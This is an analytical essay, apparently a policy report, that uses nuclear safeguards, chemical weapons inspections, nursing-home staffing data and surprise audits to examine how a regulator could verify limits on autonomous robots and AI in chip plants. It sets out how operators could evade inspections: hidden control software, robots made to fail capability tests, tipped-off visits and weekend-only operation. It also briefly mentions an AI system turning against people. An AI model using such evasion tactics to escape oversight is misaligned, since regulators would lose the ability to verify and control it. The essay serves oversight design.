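Iraq had belonged to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty since 1969, and inspectors visited its research centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, twice a year. According to the IAEA Bulletin (1992), the declared facilities were mainly two research reactors, a small fuel laboratory and a store, and together they took up little more than a quarter of the site. The press had speculated for years about secret work, but nobody had published hard information.

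Some of the secret work was happening in other buildings at Tuwaitha. The Middle East Policy Council's *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb* reports that the site housed research on two ways of enriching uranium for a bomb, one of which occupied three large buildings until 1987. The inspectors had no routine right to enter those buildings, because the standard agreement limits routine inspections to "strategic points" that the country and the agency have agreed on in advance.

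After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors with much wider powers uncovered an extensive weapons programme in Iraq. Earlier inspections of declared sites had missed almost all of it, according to the Congressional Research Service (2017). Iraq still tried to hide equipment. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) describes how inspectors traced enrichment equipment to military camps, where Iraqi personnel refused them entry at a front gate while a convoy left by the back. The inspectors photographed the convoy, and the Iraqis fired warning shots.

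The earlier inspections could have been accurate about the declared reactors and still missed the programme. A regulator that checked only a company's list of robots could make the same mistake. The Iraqis needed a convoy to move their equipment, whereas a company could remove control software over a network.

### Checking the declaration

A country must send the IAEA preliminary plans for a nuclear plant as soon as it decides to build one. Inspectors may visit every month or every quarter during construction. According to the IAEA's guidance for designers, inspectors walk through the building with detailed plans, checking that the two match and looking for features missing from the drawings. In newer plants they may use a laser scanner to record the layout, which makes later changes easier to spot. They re-examine the design information at least once a year.

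The agency also lists the equipment each plant needs to operate. It treats the plant as capable of its intended function from the day this equipment arrives until inspectors confirm that it has been removed or disabled. An autonomy limit needs a similar rule for robots sitting idle in a locked store.

Inspectors then check the nuclear material by taking the amount at the start of the period, adding what arrived, subtracting what left, and comparing the result with what is there. A small discrepancy is normal because no measurement is perfect. At an enrichment plant, a discrepancy approaching 75 kilograms of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, may lead to further checks. At some plants, inspectors also compare the amount of enrichment work the operator has declared with what the machines were designed to do.

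A regulator could draw up a similar balance for labour. Suppose a data centre logs 1,000 repairs in a month, each taking about two hours. If the technicians spent only 1,200 hours on repairs, something else must have done the other 800 hours of work. This could reveal robots already doing repairs, but robots kept in reserve would not affect the balance.

Seals and cameras save inspectors from remeasuring everything at each visit. A seal on a container shows whether anybody has opened it, and a camera can record movements between visits. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) likewise recommends that tampering with AI chips should leave evidence, even if the hardware can't prevent it. A seal on a store of robots would be useful against a company that feared losing its licence, but much less useful against an AI system that had turned on people and no longer cared what an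 inspector found.

Environmental sampling can reveal activity that has already stopped. Inspectors wipe surfaces with a cloth, and a laboratory measures the isotopes in individual particles about a thousandth of a millimetre across. Inspectors have used this method in enrichment plants since 1996. If a plant has declared that it enriches uranium to 5 percent, particles enriched to 60 percent require an explanation, even if the operator has since restored the original piping.

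### Access to places a country has not declared

The discoveries in Iraq led the IAEA's members to adopt the Model Additional Protocol in 1997. Countries that choose to accept it must describe every building on their nuclear sites and report related activities that involve no nuclear material, such as making centrifuge parts. They must also report their nuclear plans for the next ten years and their imports and exports of specified equipment.

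The protocol gives inspectors "complementary access" to more places. On a nuclear site, they can ask to see any building. They can also visit other declared locations to resolve questions about the declaration and take environmental samples at undeclared locations. If the country can't provide access to an undeclared location, it must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the agency in another way.

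The IAEA's glossary gives these periods of notice:

| Type of access | Usual notice |
|---|---|
| Routine inspection of a plant with plutonium or uranium enriched above 5 percent | At least 24 hours |
| Other routine inspections | At least one week |
| Complementary access | At least 24 hours |
| Complementary access to another building during a visit to the same site | At least 2 hours, or less in exceptional circumstances |

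The agency may also carry out some routine inspections without notice. In an emergency, or when a country's explanations are inadequate, it can seek a special inspection that goes beyond the usual limits, but it must consult the country first.

Under these rules, the Tuwaitha inspectors could have asked to see the other buildings within two hours. A secret plant elsewhere would be harder to find, because the agency needs some reason to name a location. It looks for one in trade declarations, public sources and information from third parties. An autonomy regulator would have similar trouble finding robots in an ordinary warehouse, and might need delivery records to know which one to visit.

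### Inside a centrifuge hall

Checking a uranium enrichment plant raises nearly the same problem as checking an autonomy limit, because the owner could rearrange a lawful plant for a forbidden use. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 percent uranium-235. Most power reactors use fuel with up to 5 percent, and weapons use about 90 percent. Each centrifuge spins uranium gas and separates only a little of the lighter uranium-235, so a plant pipes many centrifuges together into a cascade that enriches the gas in stages.

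An operator could enrich uranium for weapons by connecting several cascades in series or by passing the enriched gas through the same cascade again. It could also feed in extra uranium and remove the product without declaring either. All of these schemes could use the plant's existing centrifuges.

The companies that built the first commercial centrifuge plants did not want inspectors to see how their machines worked. A former IAEA official recalls in PNNL's *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards* that the plant at Almelo, in the Netherlands, refused to let inspectors into the centrifuge hall. Inspectors could work outside the hall, but from there they could not rule out diversion or enrichment to higher levels.

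Walker writes in *The Hexapartite Safeguards Project* (2017) that disputes, particularly over access to sensitive areas, delayed a standard safeguards approach for more than a decade. Even Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands, partners in the same enrichment venture, struggled to agree on a position. They eventually reached a compromise with other countries and the inspectorates, called limited-frequency unannounced access, which lets inspectors into the enrichment halls at times the country can't predict.

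*Safeguards Guidance Document for Designers of Commercial Nuclear Facilities* (Durst, McGinnis and colleagues, 2009) describes how inspectors check the cascade halls of uranium enrichment plants. They typically go into the halls 4 to 14 times a year and ask to enter within two hours of notifying the national authorities. They walk through and compare the hall with an album of reference photographs, looking for new pipes, cascades joined in series, and equipment that could feed in or withdraw uranium. They can also measure the enrichment of the gas through the pipe walls and wipe surfaces to collect particles. The rules allow them to take gas samples inside the hall, but plants seldom permit it.

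A plant's layout can make these checks much easier. Durst and colleagues advise designers to label or colour-code the pipes and keep them visible, or to run them under hatches that inspectors can open. An inspector should be able to follow each pipe and walk the hall from end to end. They also advise against hidden basements next to the hall, because these would attract suspicion. An autonomy limit could likewise require separate, labelled networks for the machines that people control, and ban locked rooms beside the production floor.

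Inspectors do not need to see inside the centrifuges. The casings hide the rotors and bearings, and operators may cover instrument displays that would reveal how the machines run. Operators can also set a fixed route from which inspectors can see the pipes but not secret equipment. The IAEA accepts curtains and covers only when restricting access cannot protect the secret adequately. Photograph albums stay at the plant in a container under two seals, one from the IAEA and one from the national authorities, so neither can open it without the other knowing.

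The Additional Protocol calls such arrangements "managed access". They must not stop inspectors from obtaining credible assurance that nothing undeclared is there. If an operator hides too much, the agency can arrange another visit or refer the matter to its governing board.

A chipmaker could probably accept an inspection on these terms, because an inspector can count robots without learning the recipe for a chip. Inspectors can ignore the inside of a centrifuge because the forbidden change is usually in the pipes, but in an automated fab the change might be in the control software, which is among the things the company would most want to keep secret.

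The timing would also need to change. Some countries do not allow these visits at night, at weekends or on holidays, when a plant might be running with nobody there. Two hours is probably too short to reconnect several cascades and remove every particle of highly enriched uranium, but it would be long enough to drive a few dozen robots away in a lorry, and deleting a program would take far less time.

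### How many machines to inspect

Inspectors can't measure every container in a large store, so they choose some at random. Suppose that a store has N containers and the operator has altered d of them. If the inspectors examine n, each altered container has a chance of about 1 − n/N of escaping. The chance that all d escape is therefore about (1 − n/N)^d. Setting this equal to β, the largest chance of missing them all that the inspectors will accept, gives the IAEA's formula:

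n = N(1 − β^(1/d))

Inspectors who want a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of 10 altered units among 200 set β to 0.05, N to 200 and d to 10. The tenth root of 0.05 is about 0.741, so n is 200 × 0.259, or 51.8. They round up and examine 52 units.

The formula gives a sample slightly larger than needed, because setting aside each unaltered unit after examining it makes the next more likely to be altered. An exact calculation gives 51 in this example. Krieger and Burr, in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*, found that the exact sample size is at most three units smaller in the cases relevant to safeguards.

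The number of altered units makes a large difference:

| Altered units among 200 | Units to inspect for a 95 percent chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 190 |
| 5 | 91 |
| 10 | 52 |
| 20 | 28 |
| 50 | 12 |

The IAEA does not know how many containers a cheat would alter, so it calculates the fewest that would yield enough material for a bomb. If a bomb required 25 kilograms of uranium-235 and each container held 2.5, a cheat would have to empty at least 10. A regulator could estimate in the same way how many robots a plant would need to replace its technicians. If the plant had 200 robots and 10 would be enough, the regulator would have to inspect 52 to have a good chance of finding one with undeclared abilities. If one hidden controller could run the whole plant, the regulator would have to inspect nearly everything.

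The formula also assumes that inspectors recognise every altered unit they examine. The agency calls the chance of recognising one the identification probability. If inspectors recognised only half of the altered units they examined, the chance that a sample of 52 would reveal at least one would fall from 95 percent to about 75 percent. If they recognised one in ten, it would fall to about 23 percent, and examining all 200 units would raise it only to 65 percent.

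Even these figures are probably too optimistic for software, because they depend on each altered unit giving inspectors a separate chance to notice something. If all the robots run the same program and inspectors don't recognise its hidden function in the first robot, they probably won't recognise it in the next 51 either.

### Challenge inspections

The Chemical Weapons Convention gives its members a stronger right than the Additional Protocol does. Any member can demand a challenge inspection of any place in another member's territory, declared or not. The accused country has no right to refuse, but it can manage the inspectors' access to protect secrets. The governing council of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) can stop an inspection only if three quarters of its members vote to do so within 12 hours.

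No country is known to have requested a challenge inspection since the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997, while the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons normally plans about 240 routine inspections of the chemical industry a year. The likely reasons are political. A government that demanded an inspection might have to reveal how it learned about the site. If inspectors found nothing, the accused country would look innocent and might demand an inspection in return. Members can also ask each other for explanations, which is less confrontational.

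The inspection may also come too late. The accused country gets at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors land, and can then take up to 108 hours to let them into the site. Inspectors can watch the exits for part of that time, which would help them spot a convoy like Iraq's, but five days may be enough to clean a laboratory.

A domestic regulator would not need another government to make an accusation, but for similar reasons it might hesitate to search a powerful company. It could avoid this by searching some plants at random every year, so that a search did not imply suspicion.

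Inspectors' work becomes much easier when a government cooperates, as Syria shows. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, and inspectors spent years questioning its declaration. The government fell in December 2024, and the new one cooperated. The OPCW (2026) reported that its staff had visited 20 locations since March 2025, interviewed experts from the weapons programme, and collected 19 samples and about 6,000 documents. The new authorities handed over more than 50,000 further pages. Syria may have been obliged to declare at least two of the locations visited in 2025. According to Rev's *UN Security Council Meeting on 3/10/26* (2026), a UN official told the Security Council that more than a hundred other locations may have been involved in chemical weapons work.

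### When Iran refused access

Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025, and inspectors planned to visit on 13 June. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites that morning, and the United States later joined in. Inspectors have never seen the plant. In November 2026, the IAEA told its members that it did not know the plant's exact location or whether it contained nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

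Iran has not let inspectors return to any of the bombed sites. The agency's last figure for Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60 percent is 440.9 kilograms, which could be enough for as many as 10 bombs if enriched further. Inspectors should normally verify such material every month, but by November 2026 they had not done so for 17 months. They have been able to visit the Bushehr power plant, which runs on low-enriched Russian fuel and is much less of a concern.

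Iran says inspections cannot resume while the American president threatens further attacks, according to the Associated Press's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). It has also complained about an American offer of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme, and wants assurances that inspectors will keep what they learn confidential. The United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling", according to Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026).

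Iran's refusal of access does not prove that it is building a weapon, since a country that had been bombed might refuse for the reasons Iran gave. But a country hiding uranium could give the same reasons. The inspectors' earlier knowledge also becomes less useful over time. The IAEA (2025) warned that the longer it could not verify Iran's declared material, the greater the risk that it could no longer give assurance about that material. If inspectors returned, they could not just check their old seals and continue, because somebody may have moved the material or bombing may have buried it.

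A company would find it harder than a state to keep inspectors out, since a court could order it to let them in and the regulator could suspend its licence. But it might have a plausible excuse for a delay, such as a chemical leak or a cyberattack. A law could require the plant to stop production until inspectors returned, so that delay cost the company money. Even then, the regulator would have to search the whole plant again, since a few months could be enough to install the robots it was looking for.

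### What traces autonomous capacity would leave

Nuclear inspectors have a great advantage in that enriched uranium is a physical substance with a distinctive composition. A cheat has to make it, store it and move it, and each step can leave particles behind. No substance distinguishes an autonomous plant from one that needs people. Most of the physical signs would be ordinary industrial equipment:

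| Part of the hidden capacity | What an inspector might find | Why it might prove little |
|---|---|---|
| Idle robots | Purchase records, storage space, batteries that somebody keeps charged | The company may want them for busy periods |
| Charging points, rails and floor markers | Fixed fittings that are missing from the plans | Declared robots may use the same fittings |
| Spare parts | Deliveries and unusually full shelves | Stocks also protect against late deliveries |
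| Machines altered so that robots can repair them | New handles, connectors or access panels | The changes may also help technicians |
| Test runs | Machine logs, wear, or repairs that no technician carried out | The operator could erase logs or test at another site |
| Control software | Perhaps nothing outside the computers | The operator could install it after the inspection |

These signs would be most useful together. A plant with 40 undeclared charging points, twice the usual spare parts and repairs that nobody can explain would deserve a thorough search. Inspectors could compare photographs from successive visits to see when each change appeared, as they do in centrifuge halls.

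Electricity use would probably help less. Ansari notes that power consumption and infrared images can reveal a large undeclared data centre, but that power use alone cannot distinguish AI training from other heavy computing such as climate simulation. Robots maintaining the data centre would be even harder to detect from outside. If 100 of them each drew one kilowatt while charging, they would add 0.1 percent to the demand of a 100-megawatt site, much less than its normal variation.

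Test runs may give inspectors their best chance of detecting an undeclared ability to run without staff, because an operator who had never tried it could not be sure that it would work. A full test would leave traces in many places, including production records, door logs and the staff's memories of an unexpected week off. The operator could reduce these traces by testing one task at a time on quiet nights, or by practising in a simulator. The operator would then be less certain that the whole plant could run without staff, but might accept that.

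Undeclared capacity is hardest to find in software. An inspector could record a digital fingerprint of the approved program, a short code that changes if anybody alters the file, and check later that the plant still used the same version. This would not reveal abilities that the approved version already had. A general-purpose AI model that a company bought to schedule repairs might also be able to direct robots to carry them out, so there would be no separate program to find. Inspectors could test whether the robots can do a technician's job, but the operator could make them fail.

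## What unannounced inspections find that announced ones miss

An operator that had automated its plant to save money would want to run it with robots on most days and bring in enough technicians to appear to run it when an inspector came. Unannounced inspections make this harder because the operator doesn't know when to bring the technicians in. American nursing homes, the closest real parallel, call in extra staff for inspections, and the daily staffing records that the government collects show the increase.

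### Extra staff for the inspectors

About once a year, inspectors visit American nursing homes that take money from Medicare and Medicaid, the country's main public health insurance programmes. The inspectors give no notice and stay for about five days. Homes used to report their own staffing for a short period around the inspection. Since 2016 they have had to submit staff hours from their payroll for every day of the year.

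In an early study of the payroll records, published in *Health Affairs* in 2019, Geng, Stevenson and Grabowski examined 15,399 nursing homes from April 2017 to March 2018. Seventy percent had reported more staff under the old system than their payroll showed, according to McKnight's *Staggering 75% of nursing homes almost never meet expected RN staffing levels*. More than half met the staffing level Medicare expected of them less than 20 percent of the time, according to Medical Xpress' *New data resource reveals highly variable staffing at nursing homes* (2019). Grabowski said in VUMC News' *New data reveals highly variable staffing at nursing homes* (2019) that staffing was abnormally high around an inspection and returned to normal after the inspectors left.

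A nursing home industry representative objected that comparing the two systems was like comparing Fahrenheit with Celsius, KFF Health News reported, and Medicare pointed out that the two methods covered different periods and counted hours differently. These are fair objections to the 70 percent figure, but they do not affect the rise around inspections, which is visible in the payroll records alone.

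Chen and Dillender (2025), in *Government Monitoring of Health Care Quality*, measured that rise by comparing each home with itself on the same weekday of the same month. On the peak day, nurses worked 10.2 more hours than usual and nursing assistants 6.6 more, or about two extra eight-hour shifts in total. Hours also rose for every other main type of staff, including social workers and dietitians. The homes also reduced their patient numbers, with admissions falling by 9 percent and temporary discharges rising by 4 percent, mostly because patients went to hospital and then returned to the same home. On the day after the inspection, staff hours were back to normal or slightly below.

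All this happened although the visits were unannounced. Chen and Dillender mention anecdotes about leaked dates, but they lacked reliable start dates and could not tell whether the extra staff arrived before the inspectors. For *Predictably Unpredictable Inspections* (2026), Gandhi, Olenski and Shi obtained start dates through freedom of information requests. They found that staffing jumps on the day an inspection starts and stays high for about four days, and they concluded that homes were mostly not getting tip-offs about exact dates. Managers probably start calling in staff when the inspectors arrive, partly so that someone can show the inspectors around.

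An inspector at a chip plant should count the people and note what each is doing in the first hour, because by the second day the operator could have filled the building with extra staff.

Inspection results can still be useful when every nursing home temporarily improves for its inspectors. Chen and Dillender estimate that staying in a home with an above-median inspection rating lowers a patient's risk of dying within 90 days by 0.8 percentage points, or about 5 percent of the average risk. The ratings probably overstate how good each home is, but they give some information about which homes are better. A ranking like this would be less useful to an autonomy regulator, which would have to decide whether a particular plant needed its staff, not just whether it needed them more than another plant did.

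### Working differently under observation

The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, inspects them without notice. Barnett, Olenski and Jena (2017), in *Patient Mortality During Unannounced Accreditation Surveys at US Hospitals*, studied about 1.7 million Medicare admissions at 1,984 hospitals from 2008 to 2012. They compared patients admitted during an inspection week with those admitted in the three weeks before and after it. Of the patients admitted in inspection weeks, 7.03 percent died within 30 days, compared with 7.21 percent of the others. After adjusting for differences between the patients, they put the gap at 0.12 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 0.01 to 0.22). In major teaching hospitals, the adjusted gap was 0.38 points.

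The effect is small, and nobody knows what caused it. Barnett and his colleagues found no significant change in *Clostridium difficile* infections or in the other safety measures they checked. But the result suggests that people work differently when they know inspectors are in the building, even if they had no time to prepare. In an automated plant, technicians might take over repairs during an inspection that robots normally do.

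None of these studies compares surprise visits with announced ones. In a trial that did, Ehlers and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned 23 Danish hospitals to an announced or an unannounced accreditation visit and found no significant difference in how well the two groups met the standards. The sample was small, and a hospital cannot do much in a few weeks about some of the things that accreditors check. Surprise ought to matter more for things an operator can change overnight, such as who is in the building.

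### Who pays the auditor

Unannounced inspections achieve little if the inspector has a reason not to report problems. In the Indian state of Gujarat, certain polluting plants must submit a yearly emissions audit, and each plant chooses and pays its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with the state regulator on all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. Under the ordinary system, 29 percent of audits falsely reported pollution below the legal limit. Audits often cost less than taking the measurements would have, so some auditors were presumably making up the numbers.

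The experimenters randomly chose half of the plants, assigned each one an auditor at random, and paid the auditor a flat fee from a central fund. An independent agency repeated a fifth of these auditors' measurements in unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on their accuracy. These auditors were 80 percent less likely than those at the other plants to report falsely that a plant complied. Their plants then cut pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, presumably because the operators expected the regulator to receive truthful reports.

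The experiment changed the auditors' selection, pay and supervision together, so nobody can tell how much the surprise visits contributed. The visits also checked the auditors more than the plants. An autonomy regulator that let chip companies hire their own auditors would need similar checks on those auditors.

In another experiment in India, described in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues doubled the rate of inspection at some plants and assigned the extra inspections at random. The plants complied only slightly more than before. The researchers think the random visits went to the wrong plants. When the regulator could choose, it inspected half of the plants less than once a year and the ones it expected to pollute most as many as ten times. In the researchers' simulations, an inspection the regulator chose reduced pollution three times as much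 as a random one, even though the regulator knew little about how much each plant polluted.

This is a good argument against relying on random visits alone. But a pollution regulator can learn from old readings and neighbours' complaints, and a new autonomy regulator would have nothing comparable. It would probably have to start with random visits to learn which features make a plant suspicious, and then send more of its inspectors to plants with those features.

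### Breast implants and surprise audits in Europe

The European Union turned to surprise audits of medical-device makers after a fraud that announced audits had missed for years. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled most of its breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved gel. About 300,000 women received PIP implants.

In Europe, a private organisation called a notified body certifies such devices and audits the manufacturer, which pays for the service. PIP's notified body, the German company TÜV Rheinland, visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008 and gave notice each time, so employees could hide the industrial silicone before the auditors came. French government inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010, after surgeons reported an unusual number of ruptured implants.

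In 2013 the European Commission recommended that notified bodies make an unannounced audit at least once every three years, with at least two auditors on site for at least a day. It said manufacturers should tell the notified body when they will not be producing, so that auditors do not turn up at an idle factory. If an auditor needs a visa, the contract should include an invitation with the date left blank. The EU's 2017 medical-device regulation made unannounced audits compulsory at least once every five years. The auditors normally have to test a sample from the factory against the approved design.

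Even one visit in five years might be enough to catch a fraud like PIP's. The company used industrial silicone all the time, so an auditor who arrived on almost any day and checked the right storeroom could have found it. A plant that ran without people on a few nights a year would be much harder to catch this way.

Lawyers for one patient argued that TÜV Rheinland could also have discovered the fraud at PIP from delivery notes and invoices, since PIP was not buying enough approved gel for the implants it sold. The EU's highest court ruled in 2017 that, under the rules of the time, notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits or examine a manufacturer's business records. An autonomy regulator could similarly compare repairs with technicians' hours, and this would work on an announced visit too, as long as the records were genuine.

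### American drug inspectors abroad

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) makes most of its domestic inspections without notice, but for a long time it nearly always warned foreign factories, which could get up to 12 weeks' notice, according to RAPS, the news service of a society for regulatory professionals. GAO's *Drug Safety* (2022), a report by the auditors of the US Congress, found that FDA investigators abroad might also rely on the factory to provide a translator. Even an inspector who arrives unannounced may then learn only what the factory wants to pass on. An inspector in a chip plant who couldn't read the control software would depend on the plant's engineers in the same way.

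The FDA had practical reasons for giving notice. Sweeney (2025), in *The FDA Drug Inspectorate Updates*, lists travel, access to the site and visas, and FDAnews' *FDA Begins Unannounced Inspections in India* (2022) mentions unreliable transport and economic zones where investigators need an escort. Sweeney adds that the main purpose of announcing a visit is to make sure the right records and people are available. Under an autonomy limit, that would be a reason not to announce the visit, because the regulator would want to know who is absent when the facility isn't expecting an inspection.

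A pilot programme of unannounced inspections began in India in March 2022. In May 2025 the FDA announced that it would use them much more widely abroad. It also planned to clarify that investigators should refuse hotels and transport arranged by the companies, and warned that it could act against any firm that delayed, limited or refused a drug inspection. Miller and Zeta, in *Investing in FDA's Inspectional Enterprise*, gave figures for the agency's India and China offices in August 2026. The last column below multiplies their totals by their percentages:

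| Office and fiscal year | Inspections | Share unannounced | Unannounced inspections |
|---|---|---|---|
| India, 2025 | 139 | 47% | About 65 |
| India, 2026 to date | 76 | 87% | About 66 |
| China, 2025 | 192 | 19% | About 36 |
| China, 2026 to date | 114 | 61% | About 70 |

The number of unannounced inspections in China nearly doubled before the year was over. In India the number had barely changed, and the unannounced share rose because the office had made far fewer announced inspections. An FDA official has since said that unannounced drug inspections rose in both countries in fiscal 2026, according to RAPS's *FDA unannounced foreign inspections in China and India increased in FY 2026*.

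These figures count visits and do not show whether surprise uncovered more problems. The FDA says it found serious deficiencies more than twice as often abroad as at home even when it gave notice, but that compares different factories. Following the results over time would be a better test. At the end of fiscal 2024, before the expansion, 13 percent of Indian facilities had the worst of the agency's inspection outcomes, the highest share of any region, according to FDA (2025). If advance notice had been helping factories hide problems, that share should rise, though it would also rise if the agency got better at choosing which factories to visit.

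Surprise inspections also depend on having enough inspectors. Waldman and Roberts (2025), in *Foreign Food Safety Inspections Hit Historic Low After Trump Cuts*, found that FDA inspections of foreign food plants had fallen to their lowest level since 2011, excluding the pandemic. About two dozen current and former officials blamed staff cuts.

### How many visits it takes

Suppose that an operator lets its robots run the plant without people on 10 percent of days, and that an inspector who came on one of those days would notice. An inspector who visits on a random day then has a 90 percent chance of missing the violation, and the chance of catching it at least once in n independent visits is 1 − 0.9^n. Four visits a year would give a 34 percent chance of catching it, and 12 visits a 72 percent chance. The regulator would need 29 visits a year to reach 95 percent.

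Leaks, delays and predictable timing make these figures worse:

| What goes wrong | Four visits | Twelve visits | Visits needed for 95 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 34% | 72% | 29 |
| The operator hears about half of its visits in advance | 19% | 46% | 59 |
| Half of all operators hear about every visit in advance | 17% | 36% | No number is enough |
| A delay at the gate lets the operator hide the violation four times out of five | 8% | 22% | 149 |
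| Inspectors come only on weekdays, and the plant runs without people only at weekends | 0% | 0% | No number is enough |

The second and third rows have the same number of leaks. If the leaks occur at random, more visits compensate for them. If an informant in the inspectors' travel office always warns the same operators, more visits won't catch those operators, and the average chance of detection can never exceed 50 percent. A regulator should therefore worry more about a permanent informant than about occasional gossip, and could reduce the risk by choosing the plant on the morning of the visit.

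Delays at the gate would undermine inspections for an autonomy limit more than they undermine most other inspections. A drug factory might need hours to clean a dirty room, but an operator can stop a plant's robots in seconds. Bringing in the missing technicians would take longer, so inspectors who got inside quickly might find no staff and half-finished products still in the stopped machines.

The last row is an extreme case of a common problem. *Payroll-Based Staffing Measures for Nursing Homes* (Williams, Zheng and White, 2019) reports that staffing in nursing homes is about 17 percent lower at weekends than on weekdays, and 38 percent lower for registered nurses. Inspectors who worked only from Monday to Friday would never see this. The regulator can also exploit such a pattern by concentrating its visits on weekends. If the plant's unstaffed days all fall at weekends, they make up about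 35 percent of weekend days, and four visits on random weekend days would have about an 82 percent chance of catching the violation.

The interval between visits can be as predictable as the day of the week. American nursing homes must have an inspection at least every 15 months, and Gandhi and colleagues found that 74 percent of inspections come between 40 and 60 weeks after the previous one. For the first 35 weeks, a home has almost no chance of a new routine inspection. In response, staffing and care decline after an inspection, stay low in the middle of the cycle and improve as the next visit approaches. Patients' survival rates follow the same pattern. Inspections of mines, restaurants and drug factories also become more likely as time passes since the last one. On such a schedule, an operator could let its robots run a plant for eight months after an inspection and then bring the technicians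 back.

Gandhi and colleagues used a model to estimate what would happen if nursing home inspections were just as frequent but came at unpredictable times. The threat of inspection now saves an estimated 886 lives a year, and unpredictable timing would save 10 percent more, the same gain as making 10 percent more inspections. However, some homes would go a long time without a visit, so the regulator would know 2.7 percent less about them in an average week. A plant with a 4 in 365 chance of a visit each day would average four visits a year but have a 13 percent chance of getting none in a given half-year.

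The number of visits is probably the harder limit. If 1,000 plants each had 29 one-day visits a year from two inspectors, the visits would take 58,000 working days. That would require about 290 inspectors working 200 days a year, not counting travel or reports. The FDA had about 200 inspectors for all human and animal drugs in March 2026 and planned to hire 45 more (Eglovitch 2026, *FDA official*). Four visits a year would need only 40 inspectors but would miss the violation in this example about two times out of three.

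### A surprise visit to an automated plant

An inspector who arrived unannounced at a chip plant at three o'clock on a Sunday morning could check things that the company could have staged with notice. The inspector could count the people there, compare the number with the declared night shift, and see which machines were moving and whether anybody was giving them instructions. If the plant was run from a control room elsewhere, a second team could enter that room at the same moment to see whether people were at the desks.

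It would be harder to establish whether the people were doing necessary work. The inspector could pick a repair from that night's log, ask who did it, and have that person do a similar one. A worker kept for show might not know where the tools were. EU auditors do something similar when they take a device from the production line instead of accepting one the manufacturer has prepared. The repair test would expose a fake technician, but it wouldn't show whether a robot could do a real technician's job.

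Surprise does not help inspectors detect capacity that the operator never uses. If the robots stay switched off all year, neither one visit nor 29 would catch them running, and the inspectors would see technicians doing real repairs. They might still notice undeclared charging points or a locked storeroom, but they could find those on an announced visit too, unless the notice gave the operator time to move them.

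Frequent surprise visits would mainly deter operators who wanted to save on wages, because robots don't reduce the wage bill while they sit idle. An operator that wanted the ability to run without staff for some other reason could keep its robots idle and pass every visit.

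## Facilities that have been run without their usual staff

A regulator could send a facility's staff away and see whether something takes over their work. This could catch an operator that keeps its robots idle, which surprise visits cannot do. No government appears to have used such a test to enforce an autonomy limit. Ships, boilers, banks and refineries have run without their usual staff for other reasons. Their owners nearly always wanted the work to continue, so they were unlikely to stage a halt. The difficulty with these cases is working out what replaced the missing people.

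| Case | Who was away | For how long | What covered for them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ship's engine room | Engineers, from the engine room only | Up to 24 hours | Engineers elsewhere on the ship |
| Steam boiler | Boiler operators | Up to 72 hours | Automatic shutdown and remote monitoring |
| US Navy engine test | Everyone | 30 days | Nothing |
| Google disaster drill | Headquarters staff | Up to several days | Staff at other sites |
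| Pandemic exercise | Up to 49 percent of staff, on paper | Three weeks | Colleagues, on paper |
| Compulsory bank leave | One employee | At least two weeks | A colleague |
| Refinery lockout | Union workers | Up to ten months or so | Managers and replacements |
| Plastics plant during COVID-19 | Everyone except 43 workers | 28 days | Long shifts by those 43 |
| "Lights-out" robot factory | Production staff | Up to 30 days, according to the company | Robots and a stock of parts |

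### Ships' engine rooms

Many merchant ships sail with nobody in the engine room at night. The engineers work there during the day and sleep at night, with one of them on call and an alarm in that engineer's cabin. SOLAS, the main international treaty on ship safety, allows this if the ship is as safe as it would be with people in the engine room, according to DNV's *Unattended machinery spaces*. DNV is a classification society, one of the private organisations that inspect and certify ships. Approval can reduce the owner's wage bill. For example, IRI, which runs the Marshall Islands' ship registry, lets approved ships carry fewer engineers.

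The U.S. Coast Guard's *MSP Process for Requesting Minimally Attended or Periodically Unattended (MAMS/PUMS) Endorsements* sets out the steps for ships moving to the American flag. The owner shows that the ship has the required automation, alarms and backup equipment, and submits procedures for testing them. If the owner also wants a smaller crew, the ship goes through a trial period. Officials then review its machinery logs, alarm records and watch schedule. They may interview the crew and may send an inspector to observe the ship under way. The alarm records are probably the most useful for judging whether the ship depends on its crew, because they show how often the machinery needed attention when it was supposed to run unattended.

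Roa (2024), in *Autonomous Machinery Control Systems for Naval Unmanned Surface Vessels*, notes that the usual rules assume people will leave the machinery for at most 24 hours. During that time, automatic equipment can start a standby pump, move fuel between tanks, or slow an engine in trouble. People still do routine maintenance, respond to alarms, restart machinery after a shutdown, fight fires and pump out floodwater. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Additional requirements for periodically unattended machinery plants* emphasizes systems that act automatically until the crew can take action.

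The approval therefore shows that an engine room can run overnight while its engineers are a few decks away, not that it can run without them for a week. The engineers also keep the automation working. Under the Dutch government's *ItoRO no.17 UMS requirements*, the crew must test the equipment used for unattended running every four months.

### Thirty days without maintenance

The US Navy wants large ships that can sail without a crew, so it needed engines that could run for much longer. In 2021, Congress required the Navy to complete 30-day (720-hour) test runs before it began developing such ships. U.S. Navy (2023) described the first run, by a diesel generator, as a "no touch" demonstration. Five other teams had completed runs by late 2024. According to U.S. Navy (2024), the rules for the last of these runs prohibited all human intervention, including maintenance and repairs.

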